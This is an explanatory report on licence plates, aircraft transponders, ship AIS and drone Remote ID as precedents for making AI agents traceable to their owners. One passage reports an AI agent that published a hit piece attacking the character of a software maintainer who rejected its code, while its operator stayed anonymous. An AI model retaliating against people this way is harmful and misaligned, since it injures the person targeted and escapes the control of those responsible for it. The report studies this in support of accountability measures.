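# Drone Remote ID and vehicle registration as precedents for attributable AI agents

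## What does it take to trace a machine to its owner?

Under vehicle registration, a government keeps a list of machines and the people answerable for them, and requires each machine to carry a mark that points to its entry. Cars carry licence plates, and aircraft carry painted registration marks. Many aircraft also carry a transponder, a radio device that sends the aircraft's identity and often its position to controllers and other aircraft. Since September 2023, United States rules have required most drones to broadcast Remote ID, a radio message with the drone's identity and position. These marks support attributability, the ability to trace a machine's actions to a responsible person or organisation. Researchers, some of them at AI companies, have proposed similar marks for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as sending messages, buying goods or running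 code.

### From a plate to a name

Early on 6 November 2023, a vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Vernon, British Columbia, and the driver left the scene. *Arrest made in fatal hit and run* (2023), by the Vernon North Okanagan RCMP, the local branch of Canada's federal police, describes how investigators found the vehicle. They identified its make and model from debris on the road. Security cameras in the area had recorded a licence plate, which led officers to a house where they found the vehicle. Police announced an arrest three days after the death.

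A search like this one depends on seven things. The car has an identifier, a number that singles out one machine. A binding ties the identifier to the thing it names, and for a plate the binding is a few screws. Other people can read the number, by eye or by camera. A registry, the database that links an identifier to a responsible party, holds an entry for it. A rule on lookup lets the police use the number to find the entry. The entry leads to a real person who can answer for the car. Finally, the law punishes anyone who drives with no plate or a false one, so the plate is usually there when the police need to trace the car.

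Each of these parts has failed somewhere, and the cases show how little the other six are worth without it.

In 2013, a hit-and-run driver in California killed a man named Michael Bonanomi. A surveillance camera caught the car on video, but the car had only paper dealership plates, which carried no number unique to it. The case was still unsolved when the Bay Area's transport agency, MTC, described it in *Assembly Speaker pro Tem Kevin Mullin, John F. Foran Legislative Award*. Mullin, the legislator behind the law that followed, said that in many such crimes nobody can identify the vehicle "beyond color, make and model". Since 2019, every car that a California dealer sells has had to leave the lot with a permanent or temporary numbered plate.

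People think least about the binding, perhaps because it is so crude. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 5201* (2024) requires drivers to fasten plates securely enough that they do not swing, but anyone with a screwdriver can remove them. In Texas, Fox 26 Houston's *Texas got rid of paper tags* (2026) describes fraudulent plates that look ordinary until a buyer notices the edge of a sticker, or turns the plate over and finds a stolen one underneath. The metal is genuine and the plate is firmly attached, but the number on it does not belong to the car.

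The same section of the California code requires plates to be upright, visible and legible, and bars drivers from fitting any frame or shield that stops a police or toll camera from recognising the characters. American drone rules once relied on a registration number marked on the outside of each small drone. Circuit Judge Pillard (2022) explained in *Brennan v. Dickson*, the federal court decision upholding the Remote ID rule, that a person could make out that number only from close up, so it was little use while the drone was flying. Even though the drone had an identifier and a registered owner, a witness on the ground had no number to report. With Remote ID, a radio receiver can pick up the drone's identifier, so nobody has to read it by eye.

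A registry can be unavailable, which is a nuisance, or wrong, which is much worse. When police in Manteca, California, picked up a plate that a van had left behind at a crash, the state's computers were offline, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *License plate leads Manteca Police to hit & run driver*. Two communications officers found the address by going through paper records of past offences involving the vehicle. In July 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Illegal alien sent to prison for role in nationwide scheme*, described a man who had used aliases, one of them a stolen identity, to license two car dealerships that did not exist. The licences gave him access to the state portal for temporary tags, which at the time did not restrict what a dealer could enter. He and his partners sold more than 550,000 tags but no cars. Because the state's own system issued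 the tags, they were harder to doubt than home-made forgeries, and they let buyers avoid registration, insurance and the police. At the sentencing, the court heard from the family of someone killed by a truck carrying one of the tags.

Tracing a vehicle to its owner requires permission to see the registration records. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 2721* forbids state motor vehicle departments to release personal information from their records except for listed uses, which include police and court work, insurers' claim investigations and the serving of legal papers. Getting permission can be harder across borders. London charges more polluting vehicles to drive in a zone of the city, and its cameras can read foreign plates, but Britain lost automatic access to EU drivers' details when it left the Union. *Thousands of EU citizens ‘wrongly fined for breaching Ulez rules’*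 (Mathers, 2024) reported that authorities in Belgium, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands said they could not share driver data for this purpose. More than 320,000 fines had still gone out since 2021, and several EU countries accused London's transport authority of getting the names illegally. The authority replied that nobody had barred its contractor from the data. Tracing often fails even between EU members. The European Commission, in *New rules for better cross-border enforcement of traffic laws* (2024), estimated that about 40% of cross-border traffic offences go unpunished because authorities struggle to identify the offender or to enforce the fine.

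Even a successful lookup may name the wrong person. GuelphToday's *Fleeing driver leaves personalized plate behind after collision* reports that a pickup truck lost its plate in a collision in Guelph, Ontario, and the driver fled. A woman soon came back in the same truck to speak to the victim, but witnesses said she had not been driving, and the driver turned out to be the owner's son. A plate identifies a car and the registry identifies its owner, but neither shows who was driving. British law therefore requires a vehicle's keeper to give the police information about who was driving when they ask for it.

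Penalties are the last requirement for tracing a machine to its owner, and the others depend on them. *Vehicles* (2015), from California's Senate Committee on Public Safety, describes the penalties at the time. Forging or altering a plate could bring jail, while failing to display one brought a "fix-it ticket", which a driver clears by correcting the fault. New cars could also run without permanent plates for 90 days, and officers could not tell from the dealer's paper in the windscreen whether the 90 days were up. The bill's author estimated that thousands of cars were on the road each day with no plate and that the state was losing $15 million a year in tolls. A driver who wanted to avoid tolls had no reason to risk jail by forging a plate when driving without one risked only a fix-it ticket.

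### What a plate leaves out

A license plate identifies a vehicle's owner. The police in Vernon could find the vehicle after the death, but they could not have used the plate to stop it beforehand or to learn where it had been. Attributability is one of several ways to oversee or control a machine, and everyday life has examples of each one without the others.

People can observe, stop or steer a machine without knowing who owns it, and having one of these abilities does not imply having the others. Someone on a beach can watch an unmarked drone overhead but can't bring it down or tell whose it is. Someone who flips a circuit breaker in a basement can interrupt whatever is running upstairs without seeing it, directing it or knowing who plugged it in. Someone who presses the call button of an old lift with no floor display can bring the lift to that floor, but can't use the button to find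 out where the lift is now, stop it between floors or identify the building's owner.

Writers on AI make similar distinctions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 paper from the AI company OpenAI (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), separately discusses making an agent's activity legible to its user, monitoring that activity automatically, attributing it to someone, and being able to shut the agent down. The paper warns that monitoring can expose private data and, in the wrong hands, become a tool of central control. Shutdown powers could be used to police harmless uses. Attribution could turn into surveillance of everyone who uses AI, so the paper suggests keeping identification optional in many settings and letting businesses require it where money or private data is at stake.

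These powers do complement each other. Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of data centres tracking agent IDs, identifiers attached to AI agents, to help work out which running job is doing harm and needs to be turned off. Someone with control over the hardware would still have to stop the job.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. This is broader than attributability, which covers only who uses an agent. The paper includes real-time monitoring and activity logs among the ways to get visibility.

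### Agents and the people behind them

The core of an AI agent is a trained model, a file of numbers called weights that anyone with a copy can run. The model needs other software to feed it instructions, carry its requests to outside tools and return the results, and the combination is the agent. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and history. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same underlying system can have different tools and can behave differently when given different prompts. Identifying the model inside an agent is therefore not enough to establish what the agent was set up to do, or who set it up.

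The deployer is the company or person who runs an agent or offers it to users. It need not be the company that trained the model. Microsoft, for example, has built OpenAI's models into its own products. The user is the person who starts an instance and gives it a goal. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI trained the model and ran the infrastructure. An outside company built the app, which made it a deployer alongside OpenAI, and a customer told the assistant which meetings to arrange. A car registry has an obvious name to list, but the scheduling assistant has three candidates, and which of them should answer for a mistake may depend on what went wrong.

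The argument for making agents traceable is mainly about deterrence. Nobody can prevent every misuse in advance, and good practice will not deter a criminal who runs an agent to defraud strangers, but a high chance of being traced might. Shavit and colleagues also want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, since otherwise nobody has a reason to take care. Chan and colleagues point out that a regulator cannot hold a malicious user to account without first identifying them.

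A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when the target of an AI agent cannot trace its owner. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking his character. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that it stayed publicly active on the code-hosting site GitHub while nobody claimed responsibility. Shambaugh could not find the operator, the one person with an obvious way to stop it. According to Shambaugh (2026), *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator came forward after six days, and then only anonymously. The operator said the agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so that no single company had the full picture.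 The agent went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

### Cooperative identification

A registry entry for MJ Rathbun would have given Shambaugh somebody to write to on the first day, but only if the operator had chosen to attach an identifier. Plates, transponders and Remote ID have the same weakness because they are forms of cooperative identification, which works only if the machine displays or broadcasts an identifier. The alternative is to detect a machine from traces it leaves regardless of its operator's wishes, such as a radar echo, debris on a road or the logs of a computer it contacted.

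Such traces are harder to suppress, but they tend to reveal less about who is responsible. In Vernon, police identified a make and model from the debris, but they found the house through the plate. The California video showed only what a car looked like. Shambaugh studied similar traces of the agent. He noted a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and that the operator's post used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones. From this and much other evidence, he put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack without its operator's direction, 20% that the operator had directed it, and 5% that a human had written it with no agent involved. He also found clues to the operator's location and demographic, which he chose not to publish. He might have found a name if he had continued, but that kind of investigation takes much more work than looking up a plate.

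Cooperative identification is indirectly useful against people who refuse to cooperate. According to Pillard, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, wanted Remote ID partly to distinguish compliant drone flyers from ones who might pose a risk. If most drones broadcast, a silent one stands out, but only to someone who has already spotted it by other means, and that person cannot tell from its silence who is flying it.

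A further difficulty with AI agents, which Shavit and colleagues concede, is that people can be harmed by an agent they never had a chance to ask for ID. A bank can refuse to deal with an agent that shows no ID, but someone whose computer is broken into with an exploit that an agent helped write never interacts with that agent. Shavit and colleagues also expect bad actors to have strong incentives for spoofing, which means sending a false identity, either invented or copied from a real one.

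Laws for identifying cars, aircraft and drones developed around physical objects that are each in one place at a time. An AI agent is software, which people can copy, run in thousands of instances at once, and operate with borrowed or stolen credentials. Which lessons from license plates, transponders and Remote ID still apply to AI agents?

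## What have licence plates and aircraft transponders achieved, and how do they fail?

Britain has required cars to carry number plates since 1904. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) now has 48 million vehicles on its register and collected more than £9 billion in vehicle tax in 2025–26, according to DVLA's *Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency*. Aircraft registers are far smaller, and air traffic controllers watch aircraft much more closely than police watch cars. Both systems depend on cooperation, and when it fails, the authorities have more evidence from other sources for some machines than for others.

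### Plates, VINs and keepers

Besides its plate, each car has a vehicle identification number, or VIN, which the manufacturer marks on the chassis and elsewhere on the body. A plate may change when the car is sold or moves to another state, but the VIN should last as long as the car. Modern VINs have 17 characters, and in North America the ninth is a check digit. To calculate it, a computer converts the other characters to numbers, multiplies each by a weight that depends on its position, adds up the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 11, with X standing for ten. The check digit can reveal a typing mistake, but it doesn't stop forgery because a forger can calculate a valid one.

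Other records connect the car to people. In the United States, a state-issued title shows who owns a car, and registration allows it to be used on the road. Britain has no title document, so the DVLA's record is of a registered keeper, who is responsible for taxing the car and answering official letters about it but may not own it. For example, a leasing company can own a car while its customer is the registered keeper.

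A licence plate does not identify the driver, so New York City enforces its speed cameras through owner liability. The owner of a speeding car owes $50 no matter who was driving, with exceptions such as stolen cars. The fine adds no points to anyone's driving licence because the city does not know who was driving. Britain does put points on the speeding driver's licence, so it requires the car's keeper to name the driver. A keeper who refuses can get a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points. Both systems shift the job of working out who was driving from the police to the owner or keeper, who probably knows.

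Owner liability has made it practical to charge for roads without toll booths. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) collected $2.5 billion in tolls on its New York bridges and tunnels in 2024, and 340 million vehicles used them in 2025, according to the MTA's *The Policy Brief* (2026). Most drivers pay through a radio tag called E-ZPass. For the others, a camera reads the plate and the MTA posts a bill to the owner. The transport news site Streetsblog (2024) reported that false, hidden or untraceable plates prevented billing for only 1.3% of crossings in 2023.

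Hit-and-run crashes are a harder test for licence plates, because the driver is trying to get away and there may be no camera. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research group, analysed fatal crashes from 2017 to 2023 in *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026). Official data had details on only 47% of the drivers who fled, essentially those whom police eventually caught. Police probably find a smaller share after less serious crashes, which they have less reason to investigate. In 2023, police recorded more than 900,000 hit-and-runs, which killed 2,872 people. Hit-and-runs accounted for about 4% of American road deaths for decades before 2010 and for 7% in 2023, so the spread of cameras has not stopped drivers from fleeing.

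Looking up a correct plate number would often have identified someone other than the driver. Of the drivers police caught, 43.5% owned the vehicle, 39.5% were driving another person's, and 7.2% were driving one owned by a company or government. Only 1.6% of the vehicles were stolen, so in most cases the registry could lead police to somebody who might know the driver. The foundation cautions that drivers who borrow a car may be easier to catch, because the owner can turn them in. If so, owners may make up a larger share of the drivers who escaped than of those caught. The foundation also notes that automated plate readers can help locate a fleeing car only when somebody already has its plate number.

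Nobody can say precisely how much crime licence plates prevent, because almost every country requires them and there are few places without them to compare. There is much better evidence on how people evade them.

### How drivers get around the plate

According to Streetsblog, New York's MTA failed to bill 4.4 million of the roughly 335.6 million crossings it handled in 2023, losing about $50 million in tolls. That was 1.3% of crossings, up from 0.5% before the pandemic. In nearly 2 million cases, something covered or blocked the plate. Temporary tags and other fraudulent plates accounted for just under a million. In another 1.4 million, roughly a third of the failures, the cameras read the plate but the MTA could not connect it to a name or address, so better cameras would not have helped.

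Other New York figures look much worse. Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, found that the city could not bill 22% of the cars its cameras caught speeding in the first half of 2023, because the plates were unreadable. His audit, as summarised by Boing Boing (2024), put the lost fines at $108 million. The gap between 1.3% and 22% exists partly because the two figures count different drivers. The toll figure covers every crossing, including those by the many drivers with E-ZPass tags. The camera figure covers only speeding cars, and drivers with untraceable plates have less reason to slow down, so a system that identifies nearly everyone can still miss a large share of the people it most needs to find.

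*Ghost Car Governance*, by the Manhattan Borough President's Office, describes an online trade in "dead" plates, which are genuine metal plates that no longer belong to any registered vehicle. An officer can identify one only by checking its number against the register. The office also noted that New York had no agreement with New Jersey or Pennsylvania to enforce each other's traffic penalties, although many drivers in New York City come from those states.

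In Britain, a "ghost plate" usually means a plate that cameras cannot read. New Yorkers also use the term for fake plates. The British kind may have a transparent film that hides the characters from a camera but not from the eye. Lancefield (2025), in the Independent, reported that cellophane, leaves or a marker pen could be enough to hide a plate from cameras. RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* reported a parliamentary group's December 2025 estimate that as many as one in 15 British vehicles, or about 3 million, might have a plate that breaks the rules. The country's more than 18,000 plate-reading cameras make about 90 million reads a day, so even a much lower rate would leave large gaps. The estimate is an upper figure, though, and Regtransfers, a dealer in personalised registrations, notes that the inquiry's funders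 included the association of British plate manufacturers, whose members could gain from tighter rules on who may make plates.

Cloning, in which a driver copies another car's number, does more harm than hiding a plate because it identifies the wrong car. Avon and Somerset Police's *Report vehicle cloning* explains that criminals often pick a car that looks like their own. The innocent owner usually learns of the cloning only when fines start to arrive. Because the copied number is valid, the fines go to the wrong person even when the cameras work and the register is accurate.

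People contacted Britain's DVLA 7,377 times in 2020 about fines or letters for journeys they did not recognise, and 10,461 times in 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2025). The minister, Simon Lightwood, warned that some of these reports came from mistakes such as a mistyped registration number. Direct Line Group's *Sharp rise in stolen and cloned plates* (2026) gives 11,394 such reports for 2025, along with 7,381 reports of stolen plates, more than double the 2021 figure. The 11,394 reports amount to about one for every 4,200 registered vehicles. The true number of clones could be higher, since the real owner may have nothing to report if the driver using the copied plate is never fined.

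Thieves also clone whole cars. They give a stolen car the identity of a legitimate one of the same type and sell it to a buyer who thinks its history is clean. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) reported seizing an average of at least one such car a week in a recent year, twice as many as in 2023. To guard against part of this scheme, the DVLA contacts a car's registered keeper if somebody applies for a registration certificate and the keeper has not reported parting with the car, according to Parallel Parliament's *Motor Vehicles* (2026). This check cannot work for vehicles with no registered keeper, and BNMA (2026), the plate manufacturers' association, reported from a parliamentary debate that there were 18,000 of them.

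Some drivers do not pay even when they are correctly identified. The MTA separates drivers who hide their plates from those who ignore its bills. Hidden and fake plates have cost it an average of $42 million a year over seven years. Drivers owed more than $202 million on tolls billed by post in 2024. Some had forgotten or could not afford to pay, but the MTA blames much of the debt on people who repeatedly refuse, and a more secure plate would not make them pay.

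### Measures against false plates in 2025 and 2026

New York has responded mainly by towing the cars. A task force of several agencies began stopping vehicles with suspect plates in March 2024. By February 2026 it had towed 6,774 vehicles, whose owners owed $60.8 million in tolls and fees, and arrested 1,644 drivers. It is unclear how much this has reduced evasion, because the MTA has given differing accounts, and each suited its purpose at the time. MTA (2025), an announcement celebrating the task force's hundredth operation, claimed a 20% drop in unbillable tolls from ghost plates. Six months later, when the MTA was asking state legislators for more powers, it described only a slight dip in 2025 and no significant decline.

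When New York suspends a car's registration over unpaid tolls, the owner can sometimes get a relative or friend to register the same car and put it back on the road. A proposed law would let the state block the car's vehicle identification number (VIN) from a new registration until somebody pays the debt, so the penalty would stay with the car even if the name on the paperwork changed.

In Britain, using a cloned plate can already bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament. The maximum fine for displaying a plate incorrectly is £1,000. In January 2026 the government published a road safety strategy and consulted on adding penalty points and vehicle seizure for altered or false plates. Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* also records proposed changes to the technical standard for plates, which would rule out the raised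 or "ghost" designs that cameras can't read reliably.

Police have looked for ways to spot the plates that cameras miss. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that officers in Greater Manchester use infrared devices at the roadside. When a suspect car comes from another area, they add a marker to the national police computer so that other forces can stop it. Some of the cars they found had been involved in armed robberies and burglaries. In September 2026 the government funded a national centre to share this kind of work between forces, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. Jervis reported in *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* that police also had new AI-based cameras to spot these plates.

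Victims of plate cloning have had less help. England and Wales launched a reporting tool for them in November 2026, according to Cedar News' *Cloned number plate victims in England and Wales to get new reporting* (2026). Police pulled over one woman's husband in the couple's own car even though she had already reported that her plates had been cloned. Once a false match has spread through police and camera databases, the owner may have to disprove it repeatedly.

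Bilkul Online's *Gujarat Police registers over 18,000 cases in drive against vehicles with improper* (2026) reported that police in the Indian state of Gujarat registered 18,014 cases and detained 4,187 vehicles in a drive against missing and improper plates. Such counts depend as much on how hard police look as on how common false plates are.

### How an aircraft identifies itself

The oldest identifier on an aircraft is the registration mark on its body, which begins with N for the United States and G for Britain. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it and cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. Registers vary in quality. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally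 accepted what owners said about themselves without verifying it.

The country of registry also assigns each aircraft a 24-bit address, a string of 24 ones and zeros for use in radio messages. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives each country a block of the roughly 16.8 million possible addresses. An aircraft normally keeps its address until it moves to another country's register. A technician programs the address into the aircraft's equipment and can make a mistake. Two aircraft sometimes transmit the same address because someone moved a transponder from one to the other without changing the address.

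Controllers use two kinds of radar. Primary radar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which shows something is there but not what it is. Secondary radar sends a radio signal that prompts the aircraft's transponder to reply. Older transponders reply with the aircraft's altitude and a four-digit code the controller assigned for that flight. A newer type, Mode S, also transmits the 24-bit address, which the radar can use to query one aircraft at a time.

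An aircraft with ADS-B, or Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, works out its position from GPS or another satellite system and broadcasts it about twice a second, with its address, altitude and speed, without waiting for a radar signal. The United States has required ADS-B in most busy airspace since 2020. A ground receiver is much cheaper than a radar and can go in places where a radar would be impractical. Pilots with the right equipment can also see each other's aircraft directly.

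ADS-B exists mainly to keep aircraft apart, but anyone who receives an aircraft's address can usually find the matching registration mark, and often the owner. Some American airports now use the broadcasts to bill for landing fees, much as the MTA uses licence plates.

### Why ADS-B has no authentication

ADS-B has no authentication, so it provides no way to check that a message came from the holder of the identity it gives or that nobody altered it. A standard 112-bit message uses 24 bits for the address and another 24 to detect transmission errors. Like the check digit in a VIN, the error check catches accidental errors, but a forger can compute a correct value for a false message.

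Digital signatures would solve part of the problem. The sender makes a code with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But a common type of signature takes up 512 bits, more than four times the length of an entire ADS-B message, and the radio channel is already crowded. That crowding is one reason the FAA bars most small drones from using ADS-B. Every country would also need a way to issue keys, cancel stolen ones and let foreign receivers check them, and airlines would have to refit aircraft that stay in service for decades.

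Open broadcasts also improve safety, because everyone can use them to avoid collisions. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about drones, describes a trade-off between this benefit and security. Authentication adds complexity and can make different manufacturers' equipment less compatible. A receiver that ignored every message it could not verify might also ignore a real aircraft with an expired key, which could be more dangerous than accepting a few forgeries. Researchers have proposed lighter authentication methods for ADS-B, but aviation authorities have not required any of them.

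### False and missing signals

Security researchers showed in 2012 that inexpensive radio equipment could produce ADS-B messages for aircraft that did not exist. In practice, false satellite signals have been a larger problem. When somebody on the ground transmits a fake GPS signal, the aircraft calculates the wrong position and broadcasts it under its own correct address. In 2024, tracking sites falsely showed airliners over the eastern Mediterranean as being at Beirut airport. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that such spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024, up from about 300 in January. Authenticating ADS-B would not have helped, because the messages came from those aircraft. Protection has to start with the satellite signal, and Veara and colleagues note that Europe's Galileo satellites began a full service for authenticating their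 navigation messages in July 2025, though a receiver must be built to use it.

False signals can also disrupt pilots' collision-warning equipment, which sends queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. In March 2025 several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment nearby on the same frequencies, despite FAA warnings.

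Missing signals have had worse consequences. In January 2025 an Army helicopter that was not broadcasting ADS-B collided with an airliner near the same airport, killing 67 people. Controllers could still follow the helicopter because its transponder was replying to their radar, but other aircraft received no direct ADS-B signal from it.

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared from controllers' screens in March 2014 when its transponder stopped transmitting. Malaysian military radar detected an aircraft turning back across the peninsula but could not identify it, and investigators connected it with the missing flight only afterwards. Hourly exchanges with a communications satellite later showed that the aircraft had flown on for hours. The radar and satellite data took days or weeks to interpret, and searchers have never found the main wreckage.

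### Checking a position independently

Controllers can check the position in an ADS-B message against radar. Secondary radar measures an aircraft's direction from the angle of the antenna and its distance from the time a reply takes to arrive. The FAA has kept a network of these radars as a backup. Primary radar can detect an aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting, though it works less well at long range and for small targets.

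Multilateration is another method, and it uses the timing of an aircraft's transmissions rather than their content. Several receivers on the ground record exactly when the same message arrives. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one receiver picks up the message ten microseconds before another, the transmitter must be about 3 kilometres closer to the first. All the points that fit that description form a curved surface. A third and a fourth receiver each add another surface, and the transmitter is where the surfaces meet. Four receivers are generally enough to find a position in three dimensions, provided that their clocks agree to within a tiny fraction of a microsecond.

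A computer can then compare the calculated position with the one in the message. Someone transmitting from a car park cannot easily pass for an airliner at 10,000 metres, because the arrival times will place the signal in the car park. The comparison also exposes an aircraft that is broadcasting a false GPS position, but it does not reveal whose aircraft it is. An aircraft that transmits its true position with another aircraft's address will pass the check. Controllers would need other evidence to detect the false address, such as a flight plan that does not match or the same address appearing in two places at once.

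### Ships and their registries

Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which also lacks authentication. The broadcast includes a nine-digit radio number that depends on how the equipment is set up. Ships also have a more durable identifier, the IMO number, which stays with the hull through changes of name, owner and flag, roughly as a VIN stays with a car.

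A captain may lawfully switch AIS off when broadcasting would put the ship in danger, for example from pirates. Smugglers and illegal fishing crews switch it off too. Researchers led by Global Fishing Watch, a monitoring group, compared satellite radar images with AIS records and reported in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many had no legal duty to broadcast, so a missing signal alone was weak evidence of wrongdoing.

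AIS data has also shown ships in places they never were. In June 2021, it showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. Some tankers carrying sanctioned oil have used the IMO numbers of scrapped ships, so a lookup returns a real entry for a ship that no longer exists.

Shipowners can also choose which country registers their ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere. International law calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but does not define one. The large registries inspect ships and expel some, but an owner they turn away can try a smaller registry with weaker checks, or buy a certificate from a fraudulent one that the supposed flag state never authorised. Most car owners have less choice because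 they have to register where they live, but the Texas dealers who sold half a million tags showed that one careless issuer can supply buyers across the country.

### What the physical body adds

When an identifier fails, the authorities can still use physical evidence about the vehicle. Cloned plates often come to light because a car can be in only one place at a time. If two cameras 300 kilometres apart read the same number within ten minutes, at least one of the plates is false or there was a camera error. The owner can sometimes prove that the real car was elsewhere, or point to a dent or roof rack that does not match the photograph.

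Officers can then inspect the car. A thief can change the plate in minutes, but would also have to remove or alter the VIN marks on the body, some of which are hidden, and the numbers on major parts. Aircraft have similar markings. Flight 370's transponder had stopped transmitting more than a year before a piece of wing washed up on the island of Réunion in 2015. Investigators confirmed that the piece came from the aircraft by matching a number inside it to the manufacturer's records.

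Authorities can also put pressure on owners they cannot name by taking physical possession of the vehicle or ship. New York's task force can tow a car with a fake plate without first establishing who owns it, and the owner has to come forward to get it back. At sea, Estonia detained a tanker called Kiwala in April 2025 because it had no valid flag. French forces boarded the same ship that September, after it had changed its name to Boracay and claimed a different flag. A false position and a false flag did not protect another tanker, the Skipper, once it was found, and the United States seized it near Venezuela in December 2025. AIS had shown it off Guyana while satellite images showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal, and Guyana's government denied having registered it.

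These powers also support attributability, because a false plate is less attractive when it can cost the driver the car.

Thieves can defeat this backstop by taking a car apart, after which no single object carries its identity. In October 2026, 32 British police forces seized more than 300 stolen vehicles in raids on "chop shops", workshops that break up stolen cars (Jervis, 2026, *Over £2.6 million worth of stolen cars seized in mass 'chop shop'*). The backstop can also fail when a machine is somewhere the authorities cannot reach. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia moved hundreds of foreign-owned airliners onto its own register, although many were still on the registers of other countries. The leasing companies that owned them had the serial numbers and the contracts, and could often see on tracking sites which Russian airport each aircraft was flying to, but they could not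 get most of the aircraft back.

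## What must a drone broadcast, and how does that lead to its owner?

The US Remote ID rule makes most drones broadcast a serial number, the drone's position, and either the pilot's position or the drone's takeoff location. This is more than a licence plate shows, because a drone's pilot may be several streets away, while police who stop a car usually find the driver inside it. Even someone who catches the drone may not learn who was flying it. The FAA proposed the rule at the end of 2019, received about 53,000 comments, and published the final version in January 2021 as Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

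### Who has to comply

If a drone's owner has to register it, whoever flies it has to comply with Remote ID. According to a summary of the rule, FAA's *Final Rule on Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft (Part 89)* (2020), a hobbyist does not have to register a drone that weighs 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less, so it needs no Remote ID. A business that flies the same drone under Part 107, the FAA's rules for most small commercial drones, has to register it and comply. The limit applies to the weight at take-off, including everything attached, so a hobbyist could exceed it by adding a light or a bigger battery.

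The rule as published (FAA, 2021) exempts few others. The armed forces do not have to register their drones, so they do not have to comply. Police and fire departments must do both, but they can ask the FAA for permission to fly without Remote ID, as can companies testing a new drone design. The rule does not cover flights inside a building or a netted enclosure. A visitor with a foreign-registered drone must send the FAA a name, contact details and the drone's serial number before flying, and keep the FAA's confirmation at the controls in case an officer asks for it.

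The published rule gave manufacturers until 16 September 2022 to start building Remote ID into new drones, though AIN's *US Remote ID Unmanned Aircraft*, a reference entry from an aviation news service, gives the date as 16 December. Pilots had until 16 September 2023 to comply. The day before, the FAA said it might not penalise violations up to 16 March 2024, in a statement quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Remote Identification*.

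### Three ways to comply

The simplest way to comply is to fly a drone with Remote ID built in, which the FAA calls a standard Remote ID drone. The drone sends a message at least once a second from take-off until the pilot shuts it down. Phones and other personal devices must be able to receive the signal, which in practice means using Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

The owner of an older or home-made drone can attach a broadcast module, a small transmitter that works out its own position. One American manufacturer gave the FAA an estimate of $50 for a module with its own battery and GPS. The messages from built-in equipment and from modules differ in a few respects:

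| Part of the message | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number, or a session ID | Module's serial number |
| Drone's latitude, longitude and altitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's speed and direction | Yes | Yes |
| Where to look for the pilot | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the take-off point |
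| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

A session ID is a temporary number that the FAA, but not the public, can match to the drone. The control station is the device the pilot uses to fly, such as a handheld controller or a phone, and its broadcast position must correspond to the pilot's location. A module has no connection to the controller, so it can only record the takeoff position. The FAA assumed that the pilot would normally stay near that spot, and it requires anyone flying with a module to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight. But a pilot could still take off from a car park and walk to the far side of a field, and the module would keep broadcasting the car park's position.

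The two kinds of equipment also differ in how well they can locate somebody in a building. Both must give horizontal positions to within 100 feet, 95% of the time. Built-in equipment must give the control station's altitude to within 15 feet, usually enough to tell a pilot on a roof from one on the pavement. A module's take-off altitude can be wrong by 150 feet, more than the height of a ten-storey building.

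Emergency status covers problems such as a low battery or a lost connection to the controller. The FAA did not require modules to broadcast it because a separate device attached to an unfamiliar drone could not easily detect such problems.

A message does not always contain a usable position. GPS often fails under bridges and between tall buildings, and the FAA was willing to accept equipment that sends zeros for latitude and longitude when it cannot determine its position. A receiver would then get the drone's serial number but not its location.

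The pilot's location was among the most disputed parts of the message. Many commenters, including some police agencies, wanted only officials to receive it. Pilots described being threatened, sometimes with guns, by people who disliked their drones, and feared that broadcasting their location publicly would make this easier. Some suggested encrypting the location. The FAA replied that it wanted anyone nearby to be able to receive the whole message, and that firefighters, for example, might need to reach a pilot quickly. It added that encryption would require a way to distribute keys, and perhaps an internet connection for every drone and receiver. It responded to the pilots' safety concerns by pointing to existing laws against assault and interfering with aircraft.

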